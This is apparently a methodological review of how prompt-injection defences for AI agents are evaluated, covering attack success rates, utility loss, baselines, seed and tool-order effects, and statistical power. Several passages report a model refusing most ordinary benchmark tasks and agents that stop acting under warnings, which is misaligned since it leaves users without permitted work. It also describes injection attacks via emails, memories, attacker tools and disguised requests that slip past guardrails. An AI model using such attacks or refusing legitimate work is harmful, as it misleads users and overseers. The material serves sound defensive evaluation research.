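Tasks lost per hijack prevented = ((1 − q) / q) × (fall in benign utility / fall in ASR)

| Share of tasks attacked | Classifier, 83.0% baseline | Classifier, 69.0% baseline | Cleaning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 8,350 | 5,530 | 1,550 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 830 | 550 | 155 |
| 1 in 100 | 83 | 55 | 15 |
| 1 in 10 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 1.4 |

Including the user tasks lost or saved in attacked runs would change each figure by less than one. The attack rate has a much larger effect. When it falls tenfold, a hijack has to be about ten times as harmful to justify the same defence. An agent that reads email from strangers may therefore need a defence that wouldn't be worthwhile for one that reads only internal documents. Kim and colleagues argue that real deployments consist mostly of ordinary use, but they don't give an attack rate, and the rates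 in the table are assumptions.

Weaknesses in the attack test also affect this calculation. If a better attack raised the success rate against the classifier from 8% to 40%, without changing the rate for the undefended agent, the classifier would prevent fewer than two hijacks in 10,000 tasks. About 2,300 tasks would then be lost for each hijack prevented.

Because attacks are rare, most alarms are false. If 10 of about 10,000 tasks contained attacks, a detector that caught all 10 and wrongly flagged 1% of the other tasks would raise about 110 alarms, 100 of them false. The same detector would look far more precise on a test set in which half the cases contain attacks.

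### The cost of protecting an agent's memory

Some agents save facts from their conversations and retrieve them later, so an attacker may try to plant a false memory. A study by Bhowmik, published in September 2026, tested four defences against this but measured only their effect on ordinary work. It used five long conversations with no attacks in them, with 750 conversation turns and 255 questions, and ran everything three times.

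Two of the defences use no model. One searches each turn for typical injection phrases, and the other checks whether the turn came from the user. A third uses a language model to check whether the turn is suspicious before the agent saves anything from it. The last, a reranker, uses a model to decide whether to trust each memory the agent retrieves.

| Defence | Change in accuracy (points) | Extra tokens | Harmless items blocked |
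|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase filter | +0.7 | 0% | 0 of 2,250 turns |
| Origin check | +0.8 | 0% | 0 of 2,250 turns |
| Model checks each turn | +4.7 | 1.5% | 9 of 2,250 turns (0.4%) |
| Reranker | +0.6 | 3.0% | 169 of 7,650 memories (2.2%) |
| All four | +4.7 | 4.5% | 9 turns (0.4%) and 101 memories (1.3%) |

None of the defences detectably reduced accuracy. But the confidence intervals extend between 2.4 and 4.6 points to either side, so the study could easily have missed a loss of one or two points. Showing that a loss is smaller than a set margin requires a test designed for that purpose.

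The gain of 4.7 points is probably not a benefit of the defence. When the model blocks a turn, the agent saves different memories from the turns that follow, and that alone can change its answers. Even with the origin check, which never blocked anything, accuracy in one conversation differed from the baseline by 9 points. The origin check's lack of false alarms is also meaningless, because the dataset doesn't record where a turn came from. The study treated every turn as the user's, so the check could never have blocked one. The 9 blocked turns are the same 3 turns counted in each of the three runs.

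The reranker's results show why accuracy alone isn't enough to measure a defence's effect on ordinary work. The reranker withheld at least one memory from 14.9% of questions. An annotator examined 50 of the dropped memories, with Bhowmik deciding four unclear cases, and found a reason to distrust only two. Of the other 48, 26 were relevant to the question, but losing them turned a right answer into a wrong one only three times. A missing memory might do more harm in a task where every detail matters, such as checking a patient's allergies.

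An earlier version of the study attributed a 4.4-point drop in accuracy to the reranker, but the reranker arm used a different model from the baseline arm to answer questions. When Bhowmik changed only the model and left out the reranker, accuracy fell by 2.9 points, about two-thirds of that drop.

### Security and utility from different tests

A report can include both security and utility results without showing how much a defence reduces utility. *SafeClawBench* (Tian, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 600 attack cases under several sets of written safety instructions. Its utility figures come from an older set of runs on 42 ordinary tasks with seven models, only one of which also appears in the security test.

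| Instructions | Model agreed to the attacker's goal | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 46.6% |
| Short reminder before and after the user's text | 14.8% | 39.8% |
| Layered rules | 9.1% | 46.9% |
| Much longer rules | 9.2% | 44.2% |

The security column includes GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, while the utility column has GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 in their place, so we can't conclude that the layered rules remove two-thirds of the failures without making the models worse at ordinary work. In the security test, the instructions reduced failures from 44.2% to 17.0% for Kimi K2.5 and from 9.0% to 5.8% for Opus 4.7, so their effect on ordinary work could also differ between models. Tian and colleagues state that their utility results do not support a claim about the trade-off, and they leave testing security and utility on the same models to future work.

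Their results also show that a refusal count can miss most failures on ordinary tasks. The older models wrongly refused 0.2% of these tasks on average but failed more than half of them.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, October 2026) studies systems in which one agent delegates work to others. CaMeL protects a single agent by keeping outside text away from the model that plans its actions. But when that agent includes the text in a request to another agent, the second agent treats it as a trusted instruction. Multi-CaMeL, the defence presented in the paper, prevents this by sending instructions and data separately.

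They tested security on MultiAgentDojo, a version of AgentDojo for such systems, with 949 attack cases per arm for each model. They measured ordinary work on the same benchmark and on AssetOpsBench, which has industrial maintenance tasks. These are simple averages over five models:

| Arm | ASR, MultiAgentDojo | Benign utility, MultiAgentDojo | Benign utility, AssetOpsBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No CaMeL | 12.9% | 67.6% | 79.5% |
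| CaMeL on each agent | 0.2% | 44.1% | 57.9% |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% | 35.5% | 54.7% |

EconoTimes' news report *Multi-CaMeL Records 0% Attack Success in AI Agent Benchmark* (2026) gives a 0% attack success rate and a utility loss of 3.2 points. Both figures are correct, and the article explains that they come from different benchmarks. But the 3.2 points are only the additional loss compared with using CaMeL on each agent. The article doesn't mention that on MultiAgentDojo, where the 0% comes from, the loss is 8.7 points compared with CaMeL on each agent and 32 points compared with no CaMeL.

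The averages also don't show which models benefited from the defence. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL, so the test could not measure any security benefit from Multi-CaMeL, which lowered the model's benign utility from 86.6% to 66.0%. The defence may still be useful, since Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5 might fail against stronger attacks than the benchmark contains. Multi-CaMeL is designed to stop outside text from adding new actions to the agents' plans, however persuasive the text is, and a test with weak attacks can't measure the value of that protection.

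Removing tasks from the utility test can also hide lost utility. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks, perhaps because it recognised a security benchmark, and they give its results with and without those tasks. Multi-CaMeL reduced the number of tasks completed from 67 to 51 on the full set, but only from 41 to 38 when the 52 were excluded. The model therefore completed 26 of the supposedly refused tasks without CaMeL and 13 with Multi-CaMeL, so excluding them leaves 13 of the 16 lost completions out of the comparison.

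The exclusion of 29 impossible tasks from AssetOpsBench is easier to defend, because Peters-Gill and colleagues kept any task that some model appeared to have completed with real data in any arm. They also published the results for the full set.

### Combined scores

People choosing a defence want a ranking, which a combined score provides and separate figures for attacks, lost tasks, delay and false alarms don't. Some benchmarks report a combined score. Bhowmik notes, for example, that Agent Security Bench merges utility and security into a single metric.

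A simple combined score multiplies benign utility by the share of attacks that fail. In the AgentDojo results, the Minimizer alone would score 57% (70.0% × 81.8%), and the Minimizer with the cleaning model would score 58% (58.4% × 100%). The scores are almost equal, but the Minimizer alone lets through nearly a fifth of attacks, while adding the cleaning model means far fewer ordinary tasks are completed. With 10 attacks in 10,000 tasks, the Minimizer alone is the better choice only if a hijack is less harmful than about 640 lost tasks. The score doesn't help with that choice, which could reasonably differ between a bank and a newsletter publisher.

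Any combined score contains an assumption about how common and how harmful attacks are. Multiplication hides that assumption, whereas a weighted sum can state it:

Expected cost per task = (1 − q) × (1 − benign utility) + q × ASR × h

Here *q* is the attack rate and *h* is the harm of one hijack, measured in lost tasks. The formula leaves out delay, false alarms that don't stop a task, and user tasks lost during attacks. A company could add these with its own weights, but only if the report gives the separate figures, because benign utility and attack success can't be recovered from the combined score.

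Separate figures are also easier to use than the objection suggests. The cleaning model had a lower attack success rate and a higher benign utility than the Minimizer, so it is the better choice on those two measures, however a reader weights them. Readers need to judge how many lost tasks they would accept to prevent a hijack only when one defence has the lower attack success rate and another has the higher benign utility.

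Even the security half of a score can combine results that should be reported separately. Tian and colleagues checked whether a model agreed to an attacker's goal in its answer, and separately whether it caused harm when it had working tools in a sandbox. In 291 of the 347 harmful sandbox runs, the same model, under the same instructions, had passed the answer check for that case. The layered rules and the longer rules were almost tied on the answer check, at 9.1% and 9.2%. In the sandbox, the longer rules did slightly better, with 71 harmful runs in 3,000 against 76 for the layered rules. But when Tian and colleagues looked for evidence of harm in the failed answers, they found 160 cases with the longer rules and 119 with the layered ones.

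## Whether the defence caused the difference

An attack on a defended agent can fail because the defence blocked it, because the model ignored the planted text, because the agent did nothing, or because the server returned an error. All four count equally towards a low attack success rate, but reports use a low rate to support three different claims: that the defended system resisted the attack, that the defence stopped it, and that the defence changed the outcome compared with no defence.

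Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *LLMail-Inject*, published data that allow a count for each claim. They ran a public competition in which participants sent emails to a simulated email assistant and tried to make it send an unauthorised message. In most set-ups a detector checked the emails, but the assistant processed flagged emails anyway, so the records show what each email would have achieved without the detector. These are the results for the roughly 371,000 emails of the first phase:

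| Claim | What has to be true | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| The defended system resisted | The attacker's goal was not reached | 368,000 (99%) |
| The defence stopped the attack | A detector flagged the email | 183,000 (49%) |
| The defence changed the outcome | A detector flagged an email that would otherwise have succeeded | 21,400 (6%) |

Only 12% of the flagged emails would have worked. The detectors still made a large difference, because about 24,400 emails would have succeeded without them and only 3,000 did. But participants wrote these emails with the detectors in mind. Without detectors, they would have written different and perhaps more effective ones.

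### A success rate that includes the agent's own refusals

*Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) presents Argus, a defence that works in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Argus compares what the agent's processes do with what the user asked for, and kills a process that tries, for example, to upload a password file. To decide whether an attack succeeded, a test program looks for the attack's effects, such as a particular file, and ignores Argus's own alerts.

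The main measure is the "defence success rate", which is 100% minus the attack success rate. It counts a run as defended if Argus prevented the harmful action or if the agent declined to attempt it, so it supports only the claim that the system resisted. Kashyap and colleagues also publish baselines, which show how much changed:

| Model | ASR without Argus | ASR with Argus | Defence success rate | Change in ASR (points) |
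|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.3% | 38.9% | 61.1% | −58.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9% | 27.9% | 72.1% | −28.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.8% | 36.9% | 63.1% | −19.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | −8.1 |

Argus has its highest success rate with Opus 4.7, where it changed the fewest outcomes, and its lowest with GPT-5.1, where it changed the most. Its average defence success rate is 74.1%, but with no defence the four models would have averaged 45.5% on the same measure, and Opus 4.7 would have scored 91.9%.

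### What the baseline must hold fixed

The baseline and the defended arm need the same cases, model version, tools, agent software, number of runs and scoring. With a static attack, the attack texts should also be the same. An adaptive attacker writes new texts for each arm, so testers can hold only the attack method and budget fixed.

The Argus baseline may not meet the requirement on cases. Kashyap and colleagues describe 126 attack scenarios, but the baseline rates fit a total of 111. For example, GPT-5.1's baseline rate of 97.3% matches 108 of 111, and no whole number out of 126 gives that percentage. Its rate with Argus, 38.9%, matches 49 of 126 and no whole number out of 111. The baseline therefore seems to lack one group of 15 scenarios, perhaps those in which the attacker tries to disable Argus. If both rates covered the same 111 scenarios, the drop for GPT-5.1 could be anywhere from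 53 to 67 points, depending on the results with Argus in the other 15. Argus clearly helped this model a great deal, but 58.4 points is too precise a figure for the drop.

Scoring can also create an apparent effect. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) had a second judge model rescore stored answers, and the measured attack success rate of undefended systems fell by 12.3 points on average. A team that used the first judge for its baseline and the second for its defended arm could credit a useless defence with a 12-point improvement. Using one judge for both arms avoids this error, but that judge may still be wrong. According to *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), some test sets contain requests labelled harmful that are not, so a high success rate on them is weak evidence about safety.

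If a defence consists of extra instructions, results may differ only because the prompt has changed, since any change of wording can affect a model. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested three hosted models on choosing and calling functions. Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning typically moved the results 11 to 58 times as much as rerunning the same prompt. Testers could add an arm with neutral text of the same length in the same place, to see how much of the difference comes from what the instructions say.

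### Who refused

Zhang and colleagues measured how many of a system's refusals come from its guardrail, a separate model that checks each request and either blocks it or passes it on unchanged. They sent harmful requests to models that read text and images, so the results do not directly apply to agents with tools, but the counting method works for any defence that records what it blocks.

When the guardrail blocks a request, the system returns a fixed refusal message and never queries the model. The researchers counted exact copies of that message as the guardrail's refusals, and a judge model identified the other model's refusals among the remaining answers. No answer can belong to both groups, so:

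Guardrail's share = guardrail blocks / (guardrail blocks + model refusals)

They applied this to one text-only guardrail, WildGuard, in front of two models, with 100 requests in each test:

| What the guardrail read | Guardrail blocks | Model refusals | Guardrail's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A placeholder, because the request was in an image | 0 | all refusals | 0% |
| The disguised request that the attacker sent | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
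| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | about 1 | 99% |

An attacker can cause either of the first two situations. The last can occur only in a test, when the testers give the guardrail information that a real attacker would hide. The attack success rate was 1% when the guardrail had this information, and 25% to 48% when it read what the attacker sent. Testers can make this mistake without noticing, because some evaluation software has only one field for the prompt and cannot distinguish the two versions.

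The total number of refusals may not show how many the defence caused. Given 100 requests in images, one model refused all 100 when protected by a guardrail that reads images, and 91 when protected by a text-only guardrail. The image-reading guardrail produced 99 of the 100 refusals, while the text-only guardrail produced none of the 91.

Even so, the guardrail's share is not its causal effect, because the model might have refused the blocked requests anyway. The undefended arms show how often that happened:

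| Guardrail and model | Form of the request | Blocks per 100 | Guardrail's share | ASR without guardrail | ASR with guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, InternVL3 | plain | 81 | 84% | 5% | 5% |
| Llama Guard 3, Pixtral | plain | 81 | 89% | 45% | 9% |
| WildGuard, InternVL3 | disguised | 28 | 45% | 57% | 48% |
| WildGuard, Pixtral | disguised | 30 | 41% | 51% | 31% |

Llama Guard 3 blocked 81 requests to each model. It prevented 36 successful attacks on Pixtral but had no measurable effect on InternVL3. This kind of guardrail reduces attack success only when it blocks a request that would have got a harmful answer. In the third row, roughly 9 of the 28 blocked requests would have got one, and a drop that small could be due to chance. WildGuard accounted for a smaller share of the refusals on Pixtral than on InternVL3, but it reduced attack success more on Pixtral. A developer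 needs the guardrail's share of refusals to check whether it works as intended, and the comparison with the undefended model to decide whether to install it.

### Verdicts that depend on the order of tools

Two arms can have the same cases, model and scoring but differ in details that reports rarely mention. Bounite and Iklassov (2026) studied such details in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, using Agent Security Bench, the benchmark that adds an attacker's tool to the agent's plan. They ran seven open-weight agents on 400 cases, each with two legitimate tools and one attacker's tool. They set up the server so that identical reruns gave identical results in every case.

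Then they changed the hash seed, a number that affects the order in which Python lists the items of an unordered collection. The seed has nothing to do with the agent, the attack or the defence. For Llama 3.1 8B, the new seed reversed the verdict in 14.2% of cases on average and 17.0% at most. For the other six agents, the averages ranged from 2.3% to 9.5%.

Most changes in verdicts between seeds did not show up in the overall attack success rate, because some attacks began to work while others stopped working. The rate never differed by more than 5 percentage points between seeds. For Gemma 3 27B, two seeds gave the same rate of 8.2%, even though 7% of the verdicts differed.

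The benchmark stores tool names in an unordered collection, so the seed determines where the attacker's tool appears in the agent's list. The verdict changed in 1,313 of the 15,331 comparisons in which two seeds produced different orders, and in none of the 5,439 in which they produced the same order.

Sorting the tools alphabetically makes the order constant but favours the attacker. The computer's sorting rule puts capital letters first, and the benchmark's attack tools have names that start with a capital, while its legitimate tools have lower-case names. Attacks on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded in 193 of 400 cases with the list sorted and in 118 with it reversed. This difference of 19 percentage points is larger than the effect of many defences. The success rate changed by 6.5 and 6.6 points for two other agents, and by at most 2.5 points for the remaining four.

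The order also affects comparisons between agents. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo were 0.4 points apart with one order and 12.6 with the other. If a real attacker can choose where the tool appears, the higher rate is the relevant one. Otherwise, an average over random orders is fairer.

Most commercial models do not give identical results on identical runs, which makes such influences harder to detect. Rerunning the benchmark without any change altered 13.8% of the verdicts for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 8.1% for Gemini 4 Argon. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that two identical runs of an agent that reasons before acting can disagree up to 35% of the time on AgentDojo. For these models, testers have to measure this variation before they can attribute a difference to anything else.

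Defences that use a model add their own variation to the results. *Ajar* (2026) scores the permissions that defences leave open, without running an agent. Repeating its test on identical input still changed every defence's score, and in single runs some defences with similar scores swapped ranks. Bounite and Iklassov also asked seven judge models whether to allow 98 proposed actions. When they reordered the evidence without changing its content, six judges changed their decisions on 17% to 91% of the actions, and the seventh on 7%.

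### The attribution margin

Bounite and Iklassov define the influence of a change, such as a new seed, as the share of cases whose verdict differs between two runs of the same system:

Influence = cases with a different verdict / cases measured in all the runs compared

To test a defence, they run both arms at two seeds and add the two influences. The sum is the attribution margin:

Margin = influence on the undefended agent + influence on the defended agent

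They attribute the difference to the defence only if it exceeds the margin at both seeds. Suppose a test has 20 cases:

| Arm | Successful attacks, seed 1 | Successful attacks, seed 2 | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 12 | 12 | 2 |
| Defence | 6 | 5 | 1 |

The influences are 10% for the undefended agent and 5% for the defended one, so the margin is their sum, 15 percentage points. The defence passes because it lowers attack success by more than that at both seeds, by 30 points at one and 35 at the other. A defence that lowered it by 10 points would fail. The undefended agent adds 10 points to the margin even though its attack success rate was the same at both seeds, because one case switched in each direction and another seed might switch both in the same direction.

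One changed verdict can move the difference by at most one case. If the measured difference is larger than the margin, no seed that changes that many verdicts or fewer can reverse its sign. This protects against the worst case, including a developer who picks a favourable seed.

The study applied this test to three defences on six agents, and five of the 18 differences passed. The first five rows below show these, and the last two rows show two of the 13 that failed.

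| Defence | Agent | Change in ASR at two seeds (points) | Margin | Attributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning added to the task | Mistral Nemo | −26.2, −25.1 | 6.2 | yes |
| Warning added to the task | Llama 3.1 8B | −23.0, −21.2 | 20.2 | yes |
| Warning added to the task | Qwen3.5-9B | −10.0, −8.5 | 5.0 | yes |
| Markers around the task | Qwen3.5-9B | −8.2, −8.5 | 5.2 | yes |
| Markers around the task | Qwen3-8B | +18.0, +20.5 | 8.0 | yes |
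| User's request repeated | Qwen3-32B | −18.5, −16.0 | 21.0 | no |
| User's request repeated | Llama 3.1 8B | −4.5, −1.8 | 25.8 | no |

The same markers made one agent safer and another more vulnerable. In the last row, the new seed changed 59 verdicts without the defence and 44 with it, which gives a margin of (59 + 44) / 400, or 25.8 points.

The test is very strict. Repeating the request lowered attack success on Qwen3-32B by at least 16 points, while the undefended rate varied by only 1.8 points across four seeds. Most readers would accept that as an effect. But the guarantee has limits, because other seeds may change more verdicts than the two the testers tried. When the researchers used the largest influence they observed between any two seeds of the undefended agent, the result for Llama 3.1 8B in the second row no longer passed.

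### Averaging over several orders

Small effects need a different test. Bounite and Iklassov replaced the benchmark's tool order with a separate random order for each case, generated from a recorded number called a key. Changing the hash seed then altered no verdicts for any of the seven agents. Changing the key still altered the verdict in 13.6% of cases with Llama 3.1 8B, but testers can run several keys and average the results.

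If the cases vary independently, the standard deviation that the order adds to an average attack success rate is:

Standard deviation = √(influence / (2 × cases × keys))

For Llama 3.1 8B, this gives 1.3 percentage points with one key and 0.5 with eight.

The averaged test uses the same keys with and without the defence, so each case has the same tool order both times. The testers calculate the change in attack success for each key. If the defence had no effect, each change would be as likely to be positive as negative. Eight keys give 2⁸ = 256 possible patterns of signs, and the p-value is the share of those patterns in which the changes add up to a total at least as far from zero as the observed total.

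On Llama 3.1 8B, repeating the user's request lowered attack success with all eight keys, by 3.5 to 6.0 points and by 4.8 on average. Only two of the 256 possible patterns of signs are that extreme, all negative and all positive, so the p-value is 2/256, or 0.8%. Adjusting for a second agent in the same test raises it to 1.6%. The researchers chose the test and drew new keys before these runs, so they could not have fitted the analysis to the result. On Qwen3.5-9B, attack success rose by 0.3 points on average, which chance could explain.

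The defence that failed the margin test on Llama 3.1 8B therefore does have a small effect when the tool order is random. The margin test checks whether an unfavourable seed could have produced the difference, while the averaged test checks whether random variation plausibly explains it. Many academic teams could run a comparison with eight keys per arm, which took 8 to 38 hours of processor time on the researchers' hardware.

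### Agents that do nothing

Both tests can show that a defence lowered the attack success rate, but a defence can do that by stopping the agent from working. The percentages that Bounite and Iklassov report for Mistral Nemo imply these counts at one seed:

| Result | No defence | Warning added to the task |
|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeded | 121 | 19 |
| Attack failed, agent used a tool | 248 | 140 |
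| Attack failed, agent used no tool | 21 | 231 |
| Excluded as inconclusive | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 400 | 400 |

With the warning, the agent made no tool call in 59% of the measured cases. It wrote plans but did not carry them out. Of the 110 attacks that worked only without the defence, 76 (69%) met no tool call when the warning was present. The benchmark scored all 76 as stopped attacks. For the other two agents that the warning protected, the share was 54% and 35%. They also completed fewer ordinary tasks. Llama 3.1 8B completed 17.0% of its tasks with the warning and 50.5% without it.

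Inaction does not explain the whole difference. In cases where Mistral Nemo used a tool, attacks succeeded 12% of the time with the warning and 33% without it. This comparison is not quite fair, because the defence affects which cases are counted. With the warning, the agent may have still used tools mainly in cases where the attack was weak.

The markers on Qwen3.5-9B look worse by this measure. With them, the agent used tools in 44% of cases instead of 81%, and among those cases attacks succeeded slightly more often than without the markers (26.0% against 24.5%). The markers stopped 55 attacks, but 22 others succeeded only when the markers were present, for a net reduction of 33.

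### Runs that measured nothing

Agent Security Bench records each attack as either a success or a failure, so it counts a crash as a failed attack. In four of Bounite and Iklassov's runs, the model software rejected the format of all 400 requests, so none reached a model. The benchmark reported an attack success rate of 0% each time.

Partial failures are harder to notice. With markers around the task, Mistral Nemo's software rejected between 64 and 71 of the 400 cases, compared with 4 without them. The benchmark reported attack success rates of 30.5% without the markers and 30.0% with them, so they appeared to make almost no difference. On the 320 cases that ran properly every time, the rate rose from 30.3% without the markers to 35.6% with them.

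The solution is a third outcome, "inconclusive", for runs that ended in a server error, a rejected request, a crash or a cut-off before the agent could act. A run in which the agent ran normally but chose not to use a tool is not inconclusive, because the test measured the agent's behaviour.

Some researchers use the label "inconclusive" more broadly. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026), a study of web agents, also applies it to runs in which the agent never encountered the attack and gave no security warning. An agent that never opens the poisoned page has not resisted the attack, but a defence might be the reason it stayed away. A report should therefore count these runs separately from server errors.

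Leaving out inconclusive cases can also bias a comparison if they differ from the measured ones. Reporting a range shows how much they could change the result. In one run with the markers, attacks succeeded in 120 of 329 measured cases, and another 71 cases were inconclusive. The success rate over all 400 cases would be 30.0% if all 71 attacks had failed and 47.8% if all had succeeded.

### Several defences at once

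Developers often add several defences at once, which makes it hard to tell which one caused a difference in the results. In the second phase of the LLMail-Inject competition, the organisers updated a text classifier, adopted newer models for a detector called TaskTracker, revised the instructions of a judge model, added defensive instructions for the assistant, removed special symbols from the emails, and blocked emails similar to earlier attacks. After these changes, nobody broke the full set of defences when GPT-4o-mini was the assistant.

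Abdelnabi and colleagues write that they cannot determine how much each change contributed. The result supports the combination under the conditions of that phase, but it gives no estimate of the separate effect of the blocklist, the new instructions or any other component. One component might have produced nearly all of the effect, while another might have been useless or even harmful.

The first phase tested the defences separately and together. In one task, attackers had to make the assistant send out a figure from another email. With GPT-4o-mini as the assistant, 60% of the teams that tried this got past the text classifier, 53% got past markers around outside text, 44% got past TaskTracker and 32% got past the judge model. When all of these defences were combined, 17% succeeded. Each of the 40 set-ups in that phase had a defence, so these percentages show how the defences compare, but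 not how many teams would have succeeded without one.

The organisers could not have run a competition for every component, but replaying saved attacks takes less effort and at least isolates the detectors. On the same 25,323 attacks from the first phase, the old text classifier caught 60.4% and the updated one 67.8%. The judge model alone caught 99.4%. Together with the old classifier and two versions of TaskTracker it caught 99.8%, so the other three detectors caught only about 100 attacks that the judge missed. However, replay is a static test, and attackers who faced only the judge might have found more ways past it.

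Combined defences can also interfere with each other. In *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks* (2026), Claude Haiku failed 10 user tasks with no defence, 7 with markers around outside text, 5 when a model paraphrased that text, and 16 with both defences. If each arm of the test had the same number of trials, the two defences made the agent less useful together, although each seemed harmless or slightly helpful alone.

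The same study shows why a baseline matters when measuring a defence's side effects. A Llama model refused 39 user tasks with no defence and about 43 with the markers. Without the first figure, all 43 refusals could be mistaken for a serious side effect of the markers.

Testing every combination of six defences would take 64 arms. A smaller design needs only 14: one with no defence, one with each defence alone, one with all six, and one for each set that leaves a single defence out. The arms with one defence show what it does by itself, and the arms that leave one out show whether it adds anything when the others are present. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026) used a simpler version, testing no defence, two types of defence separately, and both together. However, most of its targets were programs that just echo the prompt, so its results show which attacks each rule catches but little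 about how a real agent would behave.

### What to print

For every arm, a report should print counts for at least these outcomes:

| Outcome | What to record |
|---|---|
| Attack succeeded | Whether the defence raised an alarm anyway |
| Attack failed, defence intervened | What it blocked, and at which step |
| Attack failed, agent acted and the defence did not intervene | Whether the agent encountered the attack |
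| Attack failed, agent did nothing | Whether the agent refused or merely stopped |
| Inconclusive | The cause, such as a server error |

The baseline needs the same table for the same cases, with the second row empty. A paper should also count the cases in which the attack succeeded only without the defence and those in which it succeeded only with the defence. The difference between these counts is the net effect, and the second count shows any harm that the net effect would hide.

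The report should state the seed, the rule that orders the tools, and how many verdicts changed when the testers reran each arm without changing anything. If the product combines several defences, the test needs an arm for each defence alone and an arm for the combination. When separate arms are too expensive, the developer can publish the combined result with a note that the test does not show which defence was responsible.

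## Null results and what they show

A null result is a comparison that shows no difference between an arm and its baseline beyond what chance allows. Reports often shorten this to "no effect", but that phrase covers five different findings:

| Finding | What happened | What the report must give |
|---|---|---|
| The effect is small | The test ruled out any effect above a stated size | An interval, and a margin chosen before the test |
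| The test was too small | The results fit both no effect and a useful one | The number of cases and an interval |
| The baseline was near zero | Few attacks succeeded without the defence | The number of successful attacks in the baseline arm |
| The effects were mixed | The defence stopped some attacks and made others succeed | The number of cases that changed in each direction, and results by type of task |
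| The defence was idle | It never intervened | The number of interventions, and a check that it can intervene |

A developer who has shown that a defence's effect is small can drop the defence. In the other four situations the defence may still be useful, and the developer needs a different test to find out.

### What 400 cases can detect

Bhagwatkar and colleagues compared four defences for GPT-4o on the 400 cases of Agent Security Bench. Their paper gives two sets of attack success rates for the same arms, one in its summary and one in its detailed results. The last two columns use the detailed results:

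| Arm | ASR, summary | ASR, detailed results | Change (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 68.8% | 67.5% | | |
| User's request repeated | 69.1% | 66.9% | −0.6 | −7.1 to +5.9 |
| Markers (spotlighting) | 71.2% | 73.6% | +6.1 | −0.2 to +12.4 |
| Warning (instructional prevention) | 59.3% | 66.3% | −1.2 | −7.7 to +5.4 |
| Cleaning model (sanitizer) | 16.3% | 16.3% | −51.2 | −57.0 to −45.3 |

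The summary's attack success rates for the first four arms match, to two decimal places, the figures for utility under attack in the detailed results. Someone probably copied the wrong column, and Bhagwatkar and colleagues repeat the rates on their project page. The error makes a null result look like a success. The warning lowers attack success by 9.4 points in the summary, a difference that chance would rarely produce, but by 1.2 points in the detailed results.

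The intervals treat each arm as 400 independent cases and use the standard error of a difference between two rates:

SE = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

For two arms with rates near 67.5%, this is √(2 × 0.675 × 0.325 / 400), or about 3.3 percentage points. The power of a test is its chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. For 80% power at the usual 5% threshold, the true difference has to be 2.8 standard errors. Of these, 1.96 bring the expected result up to the threshold, and the other 0.84 leave only a one-in-five chance that random variation pulls it back below:

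Detectable difference = (1.96 + 0.84) × 3.3 ≈ 9 points

The cleaning model's effect was more than five times that size, so 400 cases were more than enough to detect it, but they were too few for the other defences. If repeating the user's request lowered attack success by 5 points, a test of this size would miss the effect two times in three. The results for the repeated request and the warning are consistent with a modest benefit, a modest harm or no effect. The markers may have made the agent more vulnerable, since the interval for their effect only just includes zero.

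Even with the same defence and the same cases, results varied between runs by more than most of these differences. The average and margin of error for the repeated request fit two runs with success rates of 64.0% and 69.8%, a gap of almost 6 points, if the margin is a standard deviation.

Testers can calculate a test's statistical power before they start. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, estimates how many cases a test needs to detect a given gap, or how much power a given number of cases provides. It cites Card and colleagues' 2020 finding that standard test sets in language processing are too small for many of the effects papers report as significant. Detecting a 3-point effect at Agent Security Bench's baseline rate would take about 3,800 independent cases per arm.

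### Pairing the cases

The formula above assumes that the two arms have unrelated cases, but most tests of defences use the same cases in both arms. Some attacks work with or without the defence, and others fail either way. In a paired comparison, only the cases whose outcome differs between the arms contribute to the uncertainty.

Let *b* be the share of cases in which the attack succeeded only without the defence, and *c* the share in which it succeeded only with it. The change in attack success is *c* − *b*, and its standard error is:

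SE = √((b + c − (b − c)²) / n)

When the effect is small, the squared term hardly matters, so the standard error depends on *b* + *c*, the share of cases that changed. For 400 cases:

| Share of cases that changed | Standard error (points) | Detectable with 80% power (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 44% (expected if the arms are unrelated) | 3.3 | 9.3 |
| 20% | 2.2 | 6.3 |
| 10% | 1.6 | 4.4 |
| 5% | 1.1 | 3.1 |

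If the outcome changed in a tenth of the cases, a paired test could detect a 3-point effect with about 870 cases instead of 3,800. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research by Wang (2025) showing that paired analysis can be several times more powerful. The gain is limited because some outcomes change by chance. In Bounite and Iklassov's tests on the same benchmark, changing only the random seed altered between 2% and 14% of the verdicts, depending on the agent.

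Readers can use the paired formula only if the report shows how many cases changed, which the averages for each arm do not show. For comparisons between two models, Miller recommends publishing the difference in scores, its standard error and the correlation between the models' scores. For defences, the two counts behind *b* and *c* are enough.

### Showing that an effect is small

Even a powerful test that finds no difference doesn't show how large an undetected effect could be. An equivalence test can put a limit on it. Before the test, the testers choose a margin, the largest difference they would consider unimportant. Afterwards they calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference and call the arms equivalent only if the whole interval lies between minus and plus the margin. They use 90% because the method combines two one-sided tests, each with a 5% risk of error.

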